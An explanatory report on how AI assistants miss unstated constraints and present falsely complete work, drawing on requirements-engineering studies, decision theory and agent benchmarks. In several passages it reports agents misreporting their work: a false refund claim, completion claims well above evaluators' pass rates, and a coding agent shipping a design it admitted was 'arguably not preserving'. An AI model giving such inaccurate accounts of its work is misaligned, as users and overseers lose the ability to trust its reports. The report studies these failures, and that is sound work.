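# How AI assistants miss unstated controlling constraints and produce falsely complete outputs

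## What an unstated controlling constraint is

People rarely tell an AI assistant every condition that a result has to meet. Usually this does no harm, because any sensible answer would meet the unstated conditions anyway. But sometimes an unstated condition determines which answers are acceptable, and an assistant that overlooks it can produce polished work that the user cannot use. An example spread across social media in February 2026. A user begins with "I want to wash my car" and then adds, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original post showed answers from four chat assistants, all of which advised walking.

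In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Both points are true for a person going fifty meters, so the advice sounds reasonable. But the car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and a user who walks arrives without it. This requirement follows from the goal in the user's opening words. Distance would normally settle whether to walk, but here it is irrelevant. Many people make the same mistake, and not all newer models do. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* and gave the right reason.

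The requirement that the car be at the car wash is a *controlling constraint*, meaning a condition that, if it applies, changes which output is acceptable, however good the output is otherwise. It doesn't apply in another case Li and colleagues consider, where the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car can then stay at home, so the answer depends on the distance, and walking is right. Most conditions on a piece of work don't change which output is acceptable. A memo is slightly worse if its paragraphs are longer than the reader likes, but the user cannot send it at all if it reveals a figure still under embargo.

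A constraint is *unstated* when the request does not contain it, whether the assistant could infer it, find it in the available materials, or learn it only from the user. An *underspecified request* omits or leaves ambiguous something that anyone would need to judge the result. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, divides what a task needs into a goal (the deliverable and the intended final state), context (the inputs, entities and environment) and constraints (permitted actions, approval rules, things to preserve). In this report, the term "controlling constraint" is broader and can concern any of the three. For example, if only one of several sales databases is authoritative, a report built on another one fails, even though the agent did nothing forbidden.

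*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for whether a problem contains enough information to determine its answer. It describes a problem as a set of variables, rules that link them, some known values, and a target variable Y. Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments of values that fit both the rules and the known values. The problem determines its answer if Y has the same value in every member of Ω, and is underspecified otherwise. For example, knowing only that an animal can swim leaves both penguin and dolphin as possible answers.

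The result of this test depends on which rules one counts. The car-wash question has one answer if we include the rule that a car must be present to be washed; otherwise both answers remain possible. So the same request can be sufficient for a reader who applies the rule and underspecified for one who doesn't.

An output shows *false completeness* when it looks finished and the assistant presents it as finished, but it rests on an undisclosed guess about a controlling constraint and fails that constraint. A correct guess produces a good output by luck, and disclosing a guess lets the user correct it. The answer "Walk" rests on the guess that only the person has to make the trip, and it doesn't tell the user that the assistant guessed.

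### Faults that resemble it

Ambiguity is the most closely related concept. Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from underspecification. In an ambiguous request, it is unclear which problem the user means, while in an underspecified one the problem is clear but information needed to solve it is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues use "underspecified" more broadly to cover both ambiguity and missing information, and one of their scheduling tasks shows the difference. In the ambiguous version, the instructions forbid access to clearly secret material but describe tools for reading profiles as resources for the job, so an attentive reader can see that something needs clarifying. The other version doesn't prohibit access, and nothing in its wording would prompt a question.

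Missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity because the text contains the ambiguous phrase but nothing that marks a gap. A model can fill the gap with an assumed value, without checking it or saying so, and still give a confident answer. But a reader can also overlook an ambiguity by settling on one reading without noticing the other. If that choice concerns a controlling constraint, the output will also be falsely complete.

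Hallucination, where a model states invented facts, is a different problem. Every statement in an argument for walking to the car wash could be true.

Missing an unstated constraint is different from disobeying an instruction, which the user can check the output against. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pairs programming tasks with a checklist of constraints. Even the configuration with the best compliance scores, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the coding tool Cline, failed at least one checklist item in 81.0 percent of tasks. Those failures are serious, but a reviewer with the checklist can find them. If the user never stated the constraint, the reviewer may have no checklist to use.

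*False success* is a claim that an action took place when it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that reports a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Checking the database exposes the false claim, but a falsely complete output can come with a report that is entirely true.

### Where the missing information lies

What an assistant can do about a gap depends on where the missing information is.

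Some unstated constraints are common knowledge. Li and colleagues sort everyday constraints of this kind into five families: *presence* (an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash example), *capability* (the means cannot do the job), *validity* (a precondition does not hold), *scope* (the service does not offer what the user needs) and *procedural* (a step or a time window has been missed). A nearby pharmacy is no help if it cannot fill the prescription, nor is a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. The assistant should infer all of these constraints. Asking whether the car needs to be at the car wash would waste the user's time.

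Other constraints are in files or tools that the assistant can inspect. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes test scenarios built around such constraints. In one, a user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, which a reasonable person would take to exclude active projects and files that have no backup. The assistant can infer from general knowledge that backups matter, but it has to check which files are backed up before it deletes anything, and the user may not know which ones are.

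Other information is known only to the user, who could easily state it. How people draw such information out of each other is studied mostly in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system has to do. Requirements engineers call drawing out this information *elicitation*. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes a customer who wanted a web platform for monitoring projects funded by the European Union. The analyst didn't know how the customer currently monitored the projects, but knew there must be some procedure and so could ask about it. Requirements engineers call such information a "known unknown".

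The hardest constraints to recover are those the user has but does not mention and the analyst does not suspect. Ferrari and colleagues call this *tacit knowledge*, which they define broadly as knowledge that a customer has but does not pass on to the analyst, for whatever reason. It is also called the "unknown known". *Knowns and Unknowns*, by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, explains that the phrase plays on a 2002 press briefing at which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Requirements engineers added the combination he had left out. In their account, a person may withhold such knowledge deliberately, by accident, because they cannot put it into words, or because they do not realize they have it, and these reasons call for different remedies.

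Questions help least when the user is deliberately withholding the constraint. A manager who has already chosen a supplier may ask for a "neutral" comparison and not want to explain why. The assistant can say what its result depends on, but it cannot make the manager answer its questions.

When someone withholds information by accident, asking a question is a good way to uncover it. An art historian in the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the relevant photographs existed only on paper, but he didn't mention it because he didn't think it was relevant. The analyst assumed the pictures were digital and asked whether they were in .jpg or .tiff format. The historian first checked whether the point was important, then replied that no digital archive existed. The question revealed the analyst's wrong assumption, which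 was enough for the historian to correct it.

Constraints are harder to uncover when people can't put them into words. Sporsem and colleagues spent over 80 hours observing surveyors who inspect ships for certification. Within minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments. Asked why, he cited his experience and the clues he had picked up on the way in, and called the result a "gut feeling". He thought it impossible to describe this knowledge to software developers. An assistant usually can't watch such a person work, as an analyst can, but it may be able to study the user's earlier documents or learn from the user's changes to a draft.

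Where people do not realize what they know, a direct question is likely to fail, because they do not see that they have anything to report. In interviews the surveyors simplified and generalized their work. On board, with a situation in front of them, they explained it in more detail. The developers had meanwhile filled the blanks in their picture of the surveyors with their own logic. An older version of the surveyors' checklists had marked new items in red. A later system dropped the marking, so surveyors had to hunt for new items through layers of menus, and they put the loss down to developers not understanding their work. (Sporsem and colleagues place some of the knowledge that users rely on unawares among the unknown unknowns, so the boundary between the categories is not firm.)

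Matching the technique to the gap is an established idea in the field. *Requirements elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) reviewed elicitation methods according to how well known a requirement is. Some gaps can't be revealed by any conversation between the two parties. In another interview by Ferrari and colleagues, about a smart elevator, neither the customer nor the analyst raised the certification the system would need, because neither was aware of it at the time. Only a third source, such as a regulation or another expert, can supply such a constraint. An assistant with broad knowledge of regulations may be better placed to supply it than the person it is helping.

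### One request, five responses

An AI assistant consists of a language model and the software around it. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It gets most of its general knowledge this way, including what it knows about car washes. In *preference training*, people or models standing in for them compare candidate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, assembles the information the model sees, runs its tools, and may give it a way to reach the user. All three affect how the assistant handles a request that leaves something out. For example, the model can't check a file for a missing detail if the harness doesn't give it access to that file.

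In an office example from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, a user asks an AI assistant to "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor." The thread contains internal comments about pricing strategy. Suppose they include the highest price the company is prepared to pay. The controlling constraint is that the vendor must not see these comments. The user is thinking about the project schedule further up the thread and has not mentioned this constraint.

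The assistant could *infer* the constraint. Buyers do not normally show sellers their maximum price, so it removes those messages and forwards the rest. This is quick and usually right. But if the company hired this vendor as a consultant to review its pricing, the assistant has removed the part that mattered most.

The assistant could *look up* the answer. The project folder may contain the vendor's contract, or a note on who may see the budget. Looking takes none of the user's time, but it works only if the harness gives the assistant access to the folder and someone wrote the rule down.

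The assistant could ask, but much depends on how. A user who has forgotten what is in the thread will probably answer "no" to "Do you have any special requirements?" Asking "The thread includes your discussion of the maximum price. Should I leave that out?" would point the user to what they had overlooked, much as the question about file formats did for the art historian. Asking does interrupt the user and delay the work until they reply.

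Or the assistant could *proceed with the assumption stated*. It prepares a version without the pricing messages and tells the user what it removed and why, so the user can overrule it in a few seconds. If the user can't undo an action, the assistant has to state its assumption before acting. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so here the assistant has to leave the message in the drafts folder.

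The fifth response is the *silent guess*. The assistant forwards the whole thread and truthfully reports that it has done so. It sent the right thread to the right recipient, invented nothing and broke no instruction. AM-Bench would still score this as a failure. Its *completion* score records whether the agent produced the required result, its *compliance* score records whether the agent respected the constraints, including any the request did not disclose, and success is the product of the two. Here completion is 1 and compliance is 0, so success is 0. The user sees only the completion. They would have to check the sent message for the pricing comments to discover the failure, and a user who remembered those comments would probably have mentioned them in the request.

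A cautious guess can fail in the same way. If the vendor is the pricing consultant and the assistant removes the pricing messages without saying so, the consultant receives an incomplete thread and the user believes that all of it arrived.

An assistant that misses an unstated constraint also gets no cue to ask about it. Ferrari and colleagues observe that when a customer's words make no sense to an analyst, the confusion often leads to a question that brings out tacit knowledge. When the analyst adopts a wrong reading that seems acceptable, no question follows, and the mistake stays hidden unless later confusion exposes it. Longer tasks make this worse because, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out, an early assumption shapes every later step. After forwarding the thread, the assistant might competently schedule the negotiation and draft the opening offer, and the first sign of trouble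 could be a quote from the vendor that exactly matches the company's maximum price.

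## Theoretical accounts of why a gap gets filled and when asking pays

The assistant that forwarded the pricing comments could have reviewed its work and found nothing wrong, because the thread reached the vendor and the user had asked for nothing more. Software engineers had already run into the same problem, and Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a precise account of it in the 1990s.

### Work that is correct on its own premises

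*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying and everyone who has paid to be able to enter. The software cannot detect a person entering, but it can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. To connect these events to people entering, the developer relies on two facts about the turnstile: nobody gets in without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. Given those facts, the customer gets what they want if the software locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

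The two engineers gave this reasoning its general form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), which, as Zave describes it, explains exactly how requirements, specifications and domain knowledge are related. The relation is

S, K ⊢ R

Here S is the specification (what the software does), K is the domain knowledge (what is true of the world whatever the software does) and R is the requirement (what the customer wants to be true). The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from S and K. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which writes E instead of K, adds that the deduction must need "no further knowledge of the environment". If visitors can climb over the barrier, K is false, and people get in free even though the software satisfies S.

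A developer can also get R wrong. Jackson and Zave take "nobody enters without paying" to require only that entries never exceed payments, because a strict sequence of one coin, one visitor, then the next coin would be a nuisance for a teacher paying for a whole class. A developer who read the phrase as requiring that sequence could build a turnstile that passes every test based on that reading but still inconveniences the teacher.

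For an AI assistant, S is the answer or action it produces. The request gives part of R, and the assistant fills in the rest of R and most of K from its pretraining and what the harness provides. The missing piece in the email example is part of R, that the user wants the pricing comments kept private, while in the car wash example it is part of K, that a car has to be present to be washed. Both outputs follow from the premises the assistant used, so they look correct when it checks them against those premises.

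Errors in K can be hard to spot even in carefully engineered systems. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been the braking logic's assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. Another example is a car that releases its handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The software cannot detect what the driver wants, so it monitors engine speed, on the assumption that a driver who wants to leave presses the accelerator. But starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release while the driver wants to stay put.

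Van Lamsweerde finds such errors by supposing that each assumption is false and looking for circumstances that would make it so. An assistant could test its own assumptions this way before sending an email. But whoever does the analysis still has to know that air conditioning affects the engine. The search also has no natural end because, as Jackson points out, any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

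*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) adapts the relation to AI agents by dropping the assumption that S is perfect and K fixed at design time. Instead, the agent repeatedly acts, verifies the result and refines its work, gathering knowledge as it goes. This should help when verification adds new information, such as the contents of a file or a complaint from the user. If the agent checks its work against the same K that produced a mistake, another round will only confirm the mistake.

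*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of this problem in coding agents. It uses Zave and Jackson's relation to define a fault in which an agent considers a design that meets a requirement, then commits to one that meets it only under the agent's own premises. In one task, the agent had to write a method that repairs failed fields in a data record while preserving the fields that had already converted correctly. It first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, but then chose a design that could also overwrite the correct ones, which it described as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

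Existing self-correction methods helped little on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The model GPT-5.6-Luna solved 44.25 percent of the tasks unaided and no more than 46.24 percent with any of three such methods. Wang and Zhang reached 50.22 percent by having the agent report, before it wrote code, where it had decided to handle a requirement differently from the task description, and then recheck each choice against that description. They cast the agent as an adviser to people who might revise the description, so that it could report a choice without regarding it as a mistake. The gain disappeared when they left out this role. All the requirements in these tasks were written down. An agent that has missed an unstated constraint has a harder problem, because the text it would recheck doesn't contain the constraint.

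Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Holds the Pen?* that in most agent systems the same model does the work, evaluates it and declares it finished. They found that the rates at which agents claimed completion were 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than official evaluators' pass rates. Some of those claims may be cases of false success, and wrong premises are only one possible reason for the difference.

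### Why users leave constraints out

Users could prevent many of these failures by stating the constraint, but they have good reasons not to. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. His maxim of quantity says that part of cooperating is giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Someone who asks a colleague to forward a thread to a vendor doesn't add "but leave out our maximum price", because they expect the colleague to know to do that.

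A user may not mention a constraint because it doesn't apply, or because it seems too obvious to mention. How much the assistant can infer from this silence depends on how often users mention the constraint when it does apply. Suppose it applies to 30 percent of requests of some kind, and users never mention it when it doesn't apply. If nine in ten of the users it applies to mention it, the chance that it applies to a silent user is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 percent. If only one in ten mention it, the chance is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.70), or about 28 percent, barely below the original 30. Users are more likely to mention an eccentric requirement than an obvious one, so their silence is stronger evidence against the eccentric one.

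Grice's account works best when the speaker can judge what the hearer will supply. Colleagues can judge this from their shared experience. Users have less basis for judging it with an AI assistant, because it writes like a well-informed colleague and may know more about procurement than they do, but it wasn't at last week's meeting.

Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, argue that language models will probably do poorly on tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. Their reason is that models answer more accurately on subjects that many documents in their pretraining data cover, and those documents are unlikely to include needs that nobody has spoken or written down. Their argument is plausible for the habits of a particular office. It is less convincing for a constraint that a user left unsaid but many other people have written about,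 such as the rule that buyers don't reveal their price limit. A model probably knows that rule but may not apply it.

A colleague's puzzled look would warn the user that something was missing, but a fluent answer does not. It may even reassure them because, as Breaux and Singhal note, people trust text more when it is easier to read, whether or not it is valid.

Expecting the speaker to be cooperative can also mislead the hearer. People normally mention only what is relevant, so a user who asks whether to walk or drive and gives the distance implies that both are possible and that the distance matters. Trusting the user to ask a sensible question leads the hearer toward the wrong answer.

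### When a question is worth its cost

Once an assistant suspects that a constraint might apply, it has to decide whether to ask. Decision theorists treat this as a question of the *value of information*. A reply is worth the loss it avoids compared with the best choice the assistant could make without it. Let p be the chance that the constraint applies, L the loss from ignoring it when it does, M the loss from obeying it needlessly, and c the loss from asking, including the user's time and the delay.

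Ignoring the constraint costs pL on average, and obeying it costs (1 − p)M. Without asking, the assistant should choose whichever is cheaper. If it asks and the reply is reliable, it avoids both mistakes and pays only c. So it should ask when

c < min(pL, (1 − p)M)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance (p = 0.1) that the comments in the email thread must stay private. Sending them would then be a disaster (L = 100), while removing them needlessly would be a small inconvenience (M = 5). The expected loss is 10 from ignoring the constraint and 4.5 from obeying it. If asking a question carries a loss of 2, the assistant should ask. If it carries a loss of 6, the assistant should remove the comments without asking. An assistant that compared asking only with ignoring the constraint would wrongly ask in the second case, since 6 is less than 10.

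With these losses and c = 2, asking is worthwhile when p is between 0.02 and 0.6. The assistant should ignore the constraint below that range and obey it above. A reply is most valuable when ignoring and obeying have the same expected loss, at p = M/(L + M), or about 0.048. Its value there is LM/(L + M), or about 4.8, so asking is never worthwhile if c is higher than that.

Stating the assumption in a note can make a question unnecessary, but only if the user reads the note. Suppose a note about the missing comments reduces M from 5 to 1, because the user can easily put them back. The average loss from obeying the constraint is then only 0.9, compared with 2 for asking, so a question is no longer worthwhile.

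The rule also depends on whether the user can answer. If the assistant gets a useful reply with probability r, and uses its best guess if it gets none, it should ask only when c < r × min(pL, (1 − p)M). At r = 0.4 the right-hand side is 1.8, so the question with c = 2 is not worth asking.

Asking can be worse than not asking if the user's reply is wrong. Suppose the assistant asks only whether there are any special requirements, and half the users who need the comments kept private say no. If the assistant believes them, it loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 on average, plus 2 for asking. The total of 7 is more than the 4.5 it would have lost by removing the comments without asking.

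A more basic problem is that the assistant has to think of the constraint before it can estimate p, L or M. If it never occurs to the assistant that the comments might be private, it acts as if p were zero. Ignoring the constraint then appears harmless, so no question about it seems worth asking. Making the assistant more willing to ask would not fix this. It might only ask more about the constraints it had already thought of, and ten questions with a burden of 2 each would be twice as bad for the user as ignoring the one constraint in the example.

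### Scores that reward guessing

An assistant might also suspect a constraint and guess anyway, because its training rewarded guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about factual errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. When developers optimize models for such scores, they favor models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and it points out that right-or-wrong grading gives none for requesting clarification either. Preference training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who compare answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

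Their proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and announce the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining still scores zero. The expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t. So answering has a positive expected score only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with 80 percent confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 percent confidence the expected score falls to −0.2, so the model should abstain.

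The reply to a clarifying question can raise q. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, so q = 0.5, and asking loses 0.1 points but raises q to 0.95. With the penalty at t = 0.75, guessing scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, and asking scores 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.7. Asking also wins under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, by 0.85 to 0.5, provided that someone answers the question and the model can continue. If the test ends with the model's first message, a question scores zero, which is worse than guessing under ordinary scoring and no better than "I don't know" under the penalty. Even with a penalty for errors, a developer who wants a model to ask good questions therefore needs a test that provides replies.

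A uniform penalty also doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each task. With L = 100 and M = 5, the assistant should ignore the constraint only if it is more than about 95 percent (100/105) sure that the constraint doesn't apply. In the email example it is 90 percent sure, which is enough to pass a 75 percent threshold but not enough to justify sending the comments. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harms, but they consider this impractical because harms depend on the problem, the application and the users.

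They also acknowledge that they judge errors from the prompt and response alone. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a response about cellphones is therefore not an error by their definition. For the same reason, their theory does not cover a constraint that only the user knows about.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point with TruthfulQA, a benchmark that shows how models can repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is confident people should walk short distances may put q close to 1 on the car wash question, in which case a penalty for errors gives it no reason to abstain.

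It is also unclear how well models respond to a penalty stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a case study in which four frontier models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than if they had never answered. Kalai and his coauthors published a later version of their argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

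Moon tested 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct.

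These results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose main claim is about what scoring rewards during a model's development, and larger models may follow thresholds better. But the results are a warning for anyone testing whether assistants ask when they should, because adding "you may ask questions" to a prompt could produce many more questions without making the model better at recognizing when it needs to ask.

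### Telling the explanations apart

Users can't tell what caused a silent guess, but experiments can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it, asking it to list what the goal requires should improve its answer, even though this adds no new information. If it suspects the constraint but guesses because guessing is rewarded, it should express some doubt when asked how sure it is, and it should ask more questions once they can get a useful reply. Neither change would be enough if only the user knows the constraint, though a model that suspects a gap could ask about it. More pretraining should also help much more with general knowledge, such as how car washes work, than with the habits of a particular office.

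To use these formulas, researchers have to measure how often a constraint applies to users who don't mention it, how often a question gets a correct reply, and how much users mind being interrupted. They also have to measure the side effects of any remedy, because an assistant that looks harder for hidden constraints may start obeying ones that don't exist. The theory also doesn't predict how often a person or machine thinks of the missing constraint in the first place.

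## Studies of human analysts and reviewers

Even people whose job is to find missing requirements overlook many of them. Software companies rank these omissions among their worst problems with requirements, but they can count only the ones somebody eventually noticed. Experiments measure omissions better because the researchers know what the participants could have found.

### Missing requirements in software projects

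Researchers in several countries run a family of surveys called Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE). *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) examined the answers from 14 organizations in Austria and 74 in Brazil. Respondents picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. In Austria, nine of the 14 (64 percent) picked "incomplete and/or hidden requirements", more than any other problem. In Brazil, 31 of the 74 (42 percent) picked it, while 32 picked poor communication with the customer. Respondents in both countries also ranked it first more often than any other problem, though only five Austrians and 12 Brazilians did so.

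Thirty-three of these respondents also wrote down what they thought had caused the problem. They mainly blamed unqualified or inexperienced staff, too little knowledge of the customer's field, unclear business needs and poorly defined requirements. The last of these is closer to a restatement of the problem than a cause. The others are plausible, but they are opinions, and many of the respondents were project managers, who may have been judging other people's work. The remedies they suggested included checklists, prototypes and having testers review the requirements. In experiments, neither experience nor checklists helped as much as these respondents would expect.

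For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies, each about one finished project of the practitioner's choice. Ten said that stakeholders had trouble understanding or expressing their needs and priorities. One of these projects moved an old system to a new platform. Nobody knew how the old system worked, and the customer did not know exactly what to change until tests of the new system went wrong.

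Another practitioner described stakeholders who took some features for granted, never mentioned them, and found them missing at the end. This was the only one of the 24 interviews in which Palomares and colleagues reported tacit knowledge as a challenge. The problem could still be common, because practitioners can't report an omission that nobody has discovered.

End users took part directly in elicitation in only two of the 24 projects. More often, the analysts dealt with a customer or with colleagues who stood in for one. Some practitioners explained that the users were too numerous, or that nobody yet knew who they would be. An AI assistant usually deals with its user directly, but that user may be preparing a briefing for a director whose requirements they only partly know.

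More contact with users doesn't always solve the problem. The developers of the ship surveyors' software held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then ran tests with members of that group every two or three months. Sporsem and colleagues still found that the developers had misunderstood how surveyors work, so the software worked as intended but didn't suit the job. For example, the company had added a chat function to save surveyors' discussions of difficult problems. Surveyors used it for simple matters and telephoned each other about the difficult ones, because they found that calls caused fewer misunderstandings. They were also supposed to use the application to record defects while on board. But they had only short, unpredictable breaks, and the menus took too many taps, so they took photographs or made handwritten notes.

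Requirements can also stay hidden until late in a project. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors found during integration and system testing of the software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Voyager had 87 errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects and Galileo had 122, though not all of these were missing requirements. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers of spacecraft and other complex systems continue to discover requirements after deployment. Spacecraft projects have a long testing phase in which to catch such errors, but a user who asks an assistant to forward an email has no such phase.

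### Deciding when to stop asking

An analyst who interviews a customer has to decide at some point that they know enough. In decision theory, they should keep asking as long as the next answer is worth more than it costs. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, cite evidence that people don't follow such economic rules and often stop too soon. They describe four rules of thumb that analysts may use instead:

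- *Mental list*: the analyst has a list of things to find out and stops when it is complete.
- *Representational stability*: the analyst stops when new answers no longer change their picture of the problem.
- *Difference threshold*: the analyst stops when the latest answer adds too little to what they already knew.
- *Magnitude threshold*: the analyst stops on becoming sufficiently confident that they have enough information.

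An analyst can satisfy any of these rules and still miss a controlling constraint. Suppose someone planning the menu for a company dinner asks about the date, the budget and the number of guests, and completes their list without learning that one guest has a severe nut allergy. Their picture of the dinner is stable because nothing they heard changed it. If they go on to ask about flowers and seating, the answers will add little, and they may stop before asking about allergies. They may also feel very confident. Each rule relies on the planner's own incomplete idea of what a dinner involves.

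To find out which stopping rules analysts use, Pitts and Browne had practicing analysts gather requirements for an online grocery shop. The same person always played the user, giving prepared answers from note cards. The researchers inferred each analyst's stopping rule from a questionnaire and recordings of the analyst thinking aloud. The analysts then went over the task again with one of two sets of prompts. One set had general questions beginning with who, what, when, where, why and how. The other was meant to push analysts past their usual stopping point, for example by having them build scenarios or think of counterarguments.

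The abstract of the 1998 paper reports that analysts stopped too early and that the second set of prompts reduced this risk. But the paper contains no figures to support this, and according to its results section, the analysis would come later. *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) does report results, from a laboratory study of 54 practicing analysts. The analysts' experience influenced which rules they applied, and those who used certain rules gathered more requirements and a more complete set.

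This is reasonable evidence that the decision to stop affects what analysts miss. It is weaker evidence that teaching analysts a better stopping rule would help, because the researchers observed which rule each analyst used rather than assigning one. The analysts who used better rules may also have asked better questions.

### Which questions uncover more

Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, compared three ways of prompting users for requirements: who-what-when questions, questions based on a theory of how people organize knowledge, and their own technique, based on a model of the elicitation process. Their technique drew out the most requirements.

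However, a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of requirement. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) review this experiment, which had 45 participants and again concerned an online grocery shop, in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*. They report that the three techniques did not differ significantly in how many categories of requirement the answers covered. Ten more details about the payment page are of little use if nobody has asked whether the shop will sell alcohol and so has to check customers' ages.

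Better prompts can also widen the range of requirements analysts gather. Aranda and colleagues describe another experiment by Pitts and Browne, in which 54 analysts first interviewed a user in their own way and then repeated the interview with prompts. Specific prompts, designed to overcome known obstacles to thinking, increased the number of requirements and their completeness. The researchers measured completeness by how many categories the requirements covered and how many requirements fell within each.

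Interviewers can also draw their questions from existing knowledge of the field. In an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru that Aranda and colleagues summarize, 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners interviewed people about how they decide on investments. Some followed a structured interview built on an existing model of business decisions, and others asked whatever they liked. Students with the structured interview did better than practitioners without it. A 2006 systematic review of elicitation experiments, by Davis, Dieste and colleagues, also placed structured interviews among the most effective techniques and found no clear benefit from experience.

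Structured interviews have limits too. Sporsem and colleagues write that the field generally accepts no technique has an advantage over structured interviews, yet a few days of watching surveyors taught the researchers things that interviews had not. A structured interview helps when its designer knew which subjects matter, but it can't include a question about something the designer never thought of.

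### What analysts overlook

Aranda and colleagues also ran their own experiments to find out which parts of a problem analysts miss. In 124 sessions, an analyst interviewed someone playing a client, usually for 30 minutes, and then wrote a report. In 88 sessions the problem was a battery recycling process, which was unfamiliar to the analysts, and in 36 it was a messaging application, which was familiar. The researchers had broken each problem down into just over 50 elements (concepts, activities and requirements) and trained the clients to answer any question about them.

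The researchers calculated the share of analysts who reported each element. In the recycling problem, 47 percent of the concepts and activities were usually reported and 44 percent were usually missed. In the messaging problem, the figures were 23 and 46 percent. The remaining elements showed no clear tendency either way.

The analysts therefore tended to miss the same things. The elements they found clustered around the most central ones, such as the battery and the sorting machine, or the user and the message. Aranda and colleagues suggest that analysts start from the center of a problem and work outward through related elements, and have difficulty jumping to distant ones. They call this a working hypothesis. If it is right, analysts would tend to miss controlling constraints, which are often far from the center of the topic. For example, a guest's allergy has little to do with the purpose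 of a dinner, but it can rule out an otherwise excellent menu.

When omissions overlap like this, adding a second analyst helps less. Two analysts who each find 40 percent of the elements will find 80 percent between them if they find different ones, but only 40 percent if they find the same ones. More time with the same client may not help much either. In earlier work by the same group, successive interviews tended not to reveal new elements.

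Experience made no clear difference to which elements the analysts found. This result conflicts with the opinion of the survey respondents in Austria and Brazil but doesn't refute it, because most of the participants were master's students and only 19 had five or more years of experience with requirements. A short interview about a simplified problem may also give experienced analysts little chance to use their experience.

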